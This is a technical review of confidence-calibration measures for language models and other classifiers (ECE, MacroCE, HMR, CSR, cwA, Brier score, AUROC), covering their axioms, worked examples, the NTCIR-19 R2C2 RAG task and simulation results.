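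Some of the MacroCE figures also can't be right. A score of 97.9 would require nearly every correct answer to have a confidence near 0 and nearly every wrong answer to have a confidence near 1. With ten bins, ECE would then be above 80, but the table gives 35.9. Elsewhere the paper reports an average MacroCE of 106.3, although the maximum is 100. This looks like a division error, because the averages that can be checked in the same table were calculated by dividing the totals for eight prompts by seven. The ranking conflicts are therefore weak evidence about how the measures behave.

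The same caution applies to three open models that the paper tested on the yes-or-no questions. With the standard prompt, Vicuna and Llama 2 had almost the same ECE (19.4 and 19.3) but very different MacroCE (35.5 and 71.9). FaR lowered both measures for all three models.

The paper also reports a simpler result that doesn't depend on MacroCE. With the FaR prompt, GPT-3 sometimes added a doubt to its answer, for example that the evidence was insufficient. Its accuracy was 25% on those answers and 67% on the rest. With step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 60.2% and 69.9%, so a doubt was a much weaker sign that the answer was wrong. But the 25% figure comes from only about 30 answers, 8.8% of the FaR total.

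The paper illustrates the difference between the measures with two predictions, 1 and 0, where the true label is 0 both times. The first prediction is wrong with confidence 1, and the second is correct with confidence 0. In a single bin, accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.5, so ECE is 0. MacroCE averages the calibration error on correct predictions with the calibration error on wrong ones. Both errors are 1, so MacroCE is 1, the worst possible score.

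### The harmonic mean of rewards

Sakai, whose nine-question example showed ECE improving as a mistake became more confident, proposed a replacement that uses the same two averages as MacroCE. The reward for avoiding underconfidence, R_U, is the mean confidence on correct answers. The reward for avoiding overconfidence, R_O, is 1 minus the mean confidence on wrong answers. The *harmonic mean of rewards* (HMR) combines them:

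HMR = 2 × R_O × R_U / (R_O + R_U)

A higher HMR is better, and HMR is 0 if both rewards are 0. MacroCE is 1 minus the ordinary mean of the same rewards. The harmonic mean is never above the ordinary mean and falls further below it as the rewards move apart. For example, rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 give an HMR of 0.18, and rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 give an HMR of 0.5, but MacroCE is 0.5 in both cases.

| Assignment | R_U | R_O | HMR | 1 − MacroCE |
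|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAT | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.480 | 0.500 |
| GRADED | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.571 | 0.583 |
| EXTREME | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.706 | 0.708 |

HMR ranks the three assignments in the same order as MacroCE, but the two measures can differ widely in how they rate lopsided models. The two versions of Si and colleagues' system nearly tied on MacroCE, at 44.5 and 44.8, but their HMRs are 0.50 and 0.29. The second version was confident about almost everything, which HMR penalises and MacroCE does not.

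HMR still doesn't reward honest probabilities. If a model gives every answer the same confidence c, its HMR is 2c(1 − c), which is highest at c = 0.5 whatever the accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time gets 0.18 for reporting 0.9 and 0.50 for reporting 0.5. For a single answer in a large test, the best report is again 0 or 1. With p for the answer's chance of being correct and a for the base accuracy, a report of 1 is best when

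p / (1 − p) > [a / (1 − a)] × (R_U / R_O)²

MacroCE has the same rule without the last factor. Under HMR, the cut-off rises when R_U is larger than R_O, so a model that is too confident in its mistakes improves its score by rejecting more answers.

Sakai defends HMR with three axioms. Each compares two systems that give the same answers:

1. Lowering the confidence of a correct answer must not improve the score.
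2. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer must not improve the score.
3. Doing both must make the score strictly worse.

He proves that HMR satisfies all three axioms and gives counterexamples for ECE and three other measures. He did not include MacroCE in the comparison, but it also satisfies the axioms whenever the test contains both correct and wrong answers. Lowering one correct answer's confidence by d adds d / (2n₊) to MacroCE, and raising one wrong answer's confidence by d adds d / (2n₋).

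The Brier score fails in this comparison only because Sakai used the version that covers every possible answer. In one of his examples, the correct option has probability 0.6 and one rival has 0.4, so the total squared error is 0.32. Lowering the correct option to 0.5 and giving five rivals 0.1 each reduces the total to 0.30. The Brier score for a single confidence value, (p − y)², satisfies all three axioms. The axioms are therefore a reason to prefer HMR to ECE, but not to MacroCE or to the single-value Brier score.

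HMR also handles empty groups differently. If a system makes no mistakes, Sakai sets R_O to 1, because there are no wrong answers on which it could be overconfident. This keeps the score defined, but a single mistake can then lower it sharply. A system that answers 100 questions correctly with confidence 0.9 has an HMR of 0.947. If one of those answers is wrong, R_O drops from 1 to 0.1 and HMR drops to 0.18.

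### A shared test of search systems

The R2C2 task tests HMR on a larger scale. It is part of the 19th round of NTCIR, a series of shared evaluations of search technology. In *Evaluating the Modesty of RAG Systems at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task*, Sakai, Tao and colleagues describe the task, which covers *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), where a language model answers from documents that a search component has found. They use "modesty" to mean high confidence on correct answers and low confidence on wrong ones.

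The questions are about films and have one answer each. One question, for example, is which actor starred in a film called *The Manchurian Candidate* and later played Captain America. The organisers wrote new questions because existing ones may have been in the models' training data. The documents come from Wikipedia and an encyclopedia of *Star Wars*, and the organisers divided them into about 1.1 million passages.

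Some teams retrieve passages, and others use any team's passages to produce an answer, a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100, and up to ten supporting claims. A language model discards claims that the cited passages do not support. Another model then judges whether the answer is correct, assuming the remaining claims are true, and people correct these judgements where necessary. The organisers report accuracy separately from HMR, which doesn't show how many questions a system got right. As with MacroCE, a few marking errors could change HMR noticeably if a system gives few wrong answers.

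The timetable set 1 August 2026 for the release of evaluation results and 8–10 December for the closing conference in Tokyo. In *Report on the 1st Workshop on Beyond Relevance-Based EValuation of RAG Systems*, Sakai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain that two separate rewards are of interest because correcting a system's overconfidence helps little if it makes the system underconfident. Another group at the workshop proposed a separate score for the harm a wrong answer would do in fields such as law and medicine. Neither HMR nor MacroCE accounts for this harm.

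### Mistakes at very high confidence

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object that ECE treats a gap of 0.05 the same at every level of confidence. If a model's confidence is 0.55 and its accuracy is 0.50, it makes about 11% more mistakes than it should. If its confidence is 0.95 and its accuracy is 0.90, it makes twice as many. Their *calibrated size ratio* (CSR) gives each wrong answer a weight that grows with its confidence:

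CSR = (1/N) Σ 1 / (1 − pᵢ), summed over the wrong answers

Here N is the total number of answers. A calibrated model gets a share 1 − p of its answers with confidence p wrong, and each mistake counts 1 / (1 − p), so its CSR is 1. A CSR of 10 means that a calibrated model would need a test ten times as large to produce these mistakes. Every confidence must be below 1, because a mistake made with confidence 1 would have infinite weight.

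They prove that ECE can be tiny while CSR is as large as one likes:

1. Set aside one wrong answer, and give the others confidence values that match the accuracy of their bins, so that their ECE is 0.
2. Give the remaining answer a confidence of 1 − δ, where δ is very small. It adds less than 1/N to ECE.
3. The same answer adds 1 / (Nδ) to CSR, which grows without limit as δ shrinks.

(Any confidence of exactly 1 in the first step has to be lowered by as little as necessary.) With 1,000 answers and δ equal to one in a million, ECE is below 0.001 and CSR is at least 1,000. MacroCE and the Brier score would also be almost the same for a mistake at 0.999 as for one at 0.999999. Whether they should differ more depends on how the confidence is used. Someone who accepts every answer above 0.9 loses the same amount either way, but someone who sets the size of a bet by the stated odds could lose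 far more at 0.999999.

A CSR of 1 doesn't prove that a model is calibrated, because overconfidence on some answers can offset underconfidence on others. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80 right, then gives another 100 a confidence of 0.5 and gets them all right. Each of the 20 mistakes counts 10, so CSR is 200 / 200 = 1, although ECE is 0.3.

Martin-Maroto and colleagues test whether a CSR above 1 could be due to chance by dividing the excess by its standard deviation under calibration, √(Σ pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) / N, where the sum is over all answers. They use the normal distribution to convert the result into a "risk probability". This is one minus a p-value, not the probability that the model is overconfident. It can also overstate the evidence of overconfidence in small tests. If one of ten answers given with 0.99 confidence is wrong, CSR is 10 and the risk probability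 is 0.998, which implies that a calibrated model would do this badly about 0.2% of the time, when the true figure is nearly 10%.

In their simulations, the average risk probability was at least 87% for the three overconfident patterns and at most 42% for calibrated models. In 1,000 tests of calibrated models with 100 answers each, seven results were more than three standard deviations above 1. The normal distribution predicts about one such result.

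They pair CSR with *confidence-weighted accuracy* (cwA), the share of all the confidence that went to correct answers:

cwA = Σ pᵢyᵢ / Σ pᵢ

They show that cwA minus accuracy equals the covariance between confidence and correctness divided by mean confidence. That covariance is a(1 − a)D, so cwA is above accuracy exactly when MacroCE is below 0.5.

| Assignment | CSR | cwA | MacroCE |
|---|---|---|---|
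| FLAT | 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| GRADED | 1 | 0.667 | 0.417 |
| GRADED with both values lowered by 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.733 | 0.417 |
| EXTREME | Infinite | 0.800 | 0.292 |

Lowering both of GRADED's values raises cwA without adding information, because the same covariance is divided by a smaller mean. CSR shows the resulting underconfidence, which is a reason to report cwA and CSR together.

Martin-Maroto and colleagues tried both measures on fifteen datasets with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, so the results are not about language models. They compared XGBoost's raw confidence with its confidence after recalibration by Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve, or isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases.

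| Confidence | Mean cwA | Datasets with CSR over 1 standard deviation above 1 | Over 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.876 | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.884 | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Platt scaling | 0.879 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Mean accuracy was 0.855 in all three cases. About two of fifteen calibrated models would pass the first threshold by chance, so Platt scaling's three are unremarkable, but isotonic regression's ten at the second threshold are notable. Isotonic regression fits a step function. If the top step contains only correct answers in the data used for fitting, it gets a confidence of 1, and a single mistake there on new data makes CSR enormous. The average CSR after isotonic regression was above 326,000, but a few mistakes made with near-certainty can produce an average that high, so the counts are better evidence about the typical dataset.

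### What ECE, the Brier score and AUROC cover together

Recent studies of language models use different measures. Wang and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Grimbly report both ECE and AUROC. Yang and colleagues compare models by ECE and the Brier score, ffrench-Constant and colleagues use the Brier score, and Del and colleagues use AUROC. Papers proposing newer measures also omit MacroCE. Martin-Maroto and colleagues, for example, list results for eight other measures, including ECE, the Brier score and Matsubara and colleagues' TCE. These few papers can't establish how common each measure is, but they show that researchers can address Si and colleagues' main objection to ECE without using MacroCE.

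Together, the three measures make up for each other's main weaknesses. AUROC detects constant confidence such as FLAT's, and ECE detects confidence that ranks answers usefully but is too high or too low. The Brier score responds to both problems and, unlike MacroCE, doesn't favour reports of 0 and 1.

Even so, two models can tie on all three measures and suit different users. Suppose each of two models answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right:

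| Model | Lower group | Correct | Upper group | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 answers at 0.60 | 120 | 800 answers at 0.85 | 680 |
| B | 800 answers at 0.75 | 600 | 200 answers at 1.00 | 200 |

Both models have an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0.15, an AUROC of 0.625 and a MacroCE of 0.469. Their HMR and cwA are also equal. A is better for a user who can check 200 answers, because its lower-confidence group contains 80 mistakes, while 200 answers from B's lower-confidence group would contain about 50. A user who needs answers that are almost certainly right should prefer B, which supplies 200 of them, while A supplies none. Reporting the accuracy and number of answers at each confidence level would show this difference.

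A rare but serious mistake may also have little effect on the three measures. In a test of 1,000 answers, raising one wrong answer's confidence from 0.9 to 0.999999 changes ECE by at most about 0.002, even if the answer moves to another bin, and the Brier score by about 0.0002. AUROC changes only if the answer's confidence rises above that of a correct answer. When one such mistake could do serious harm, a list of the most confident wrong answers is more informative than any of these averages.
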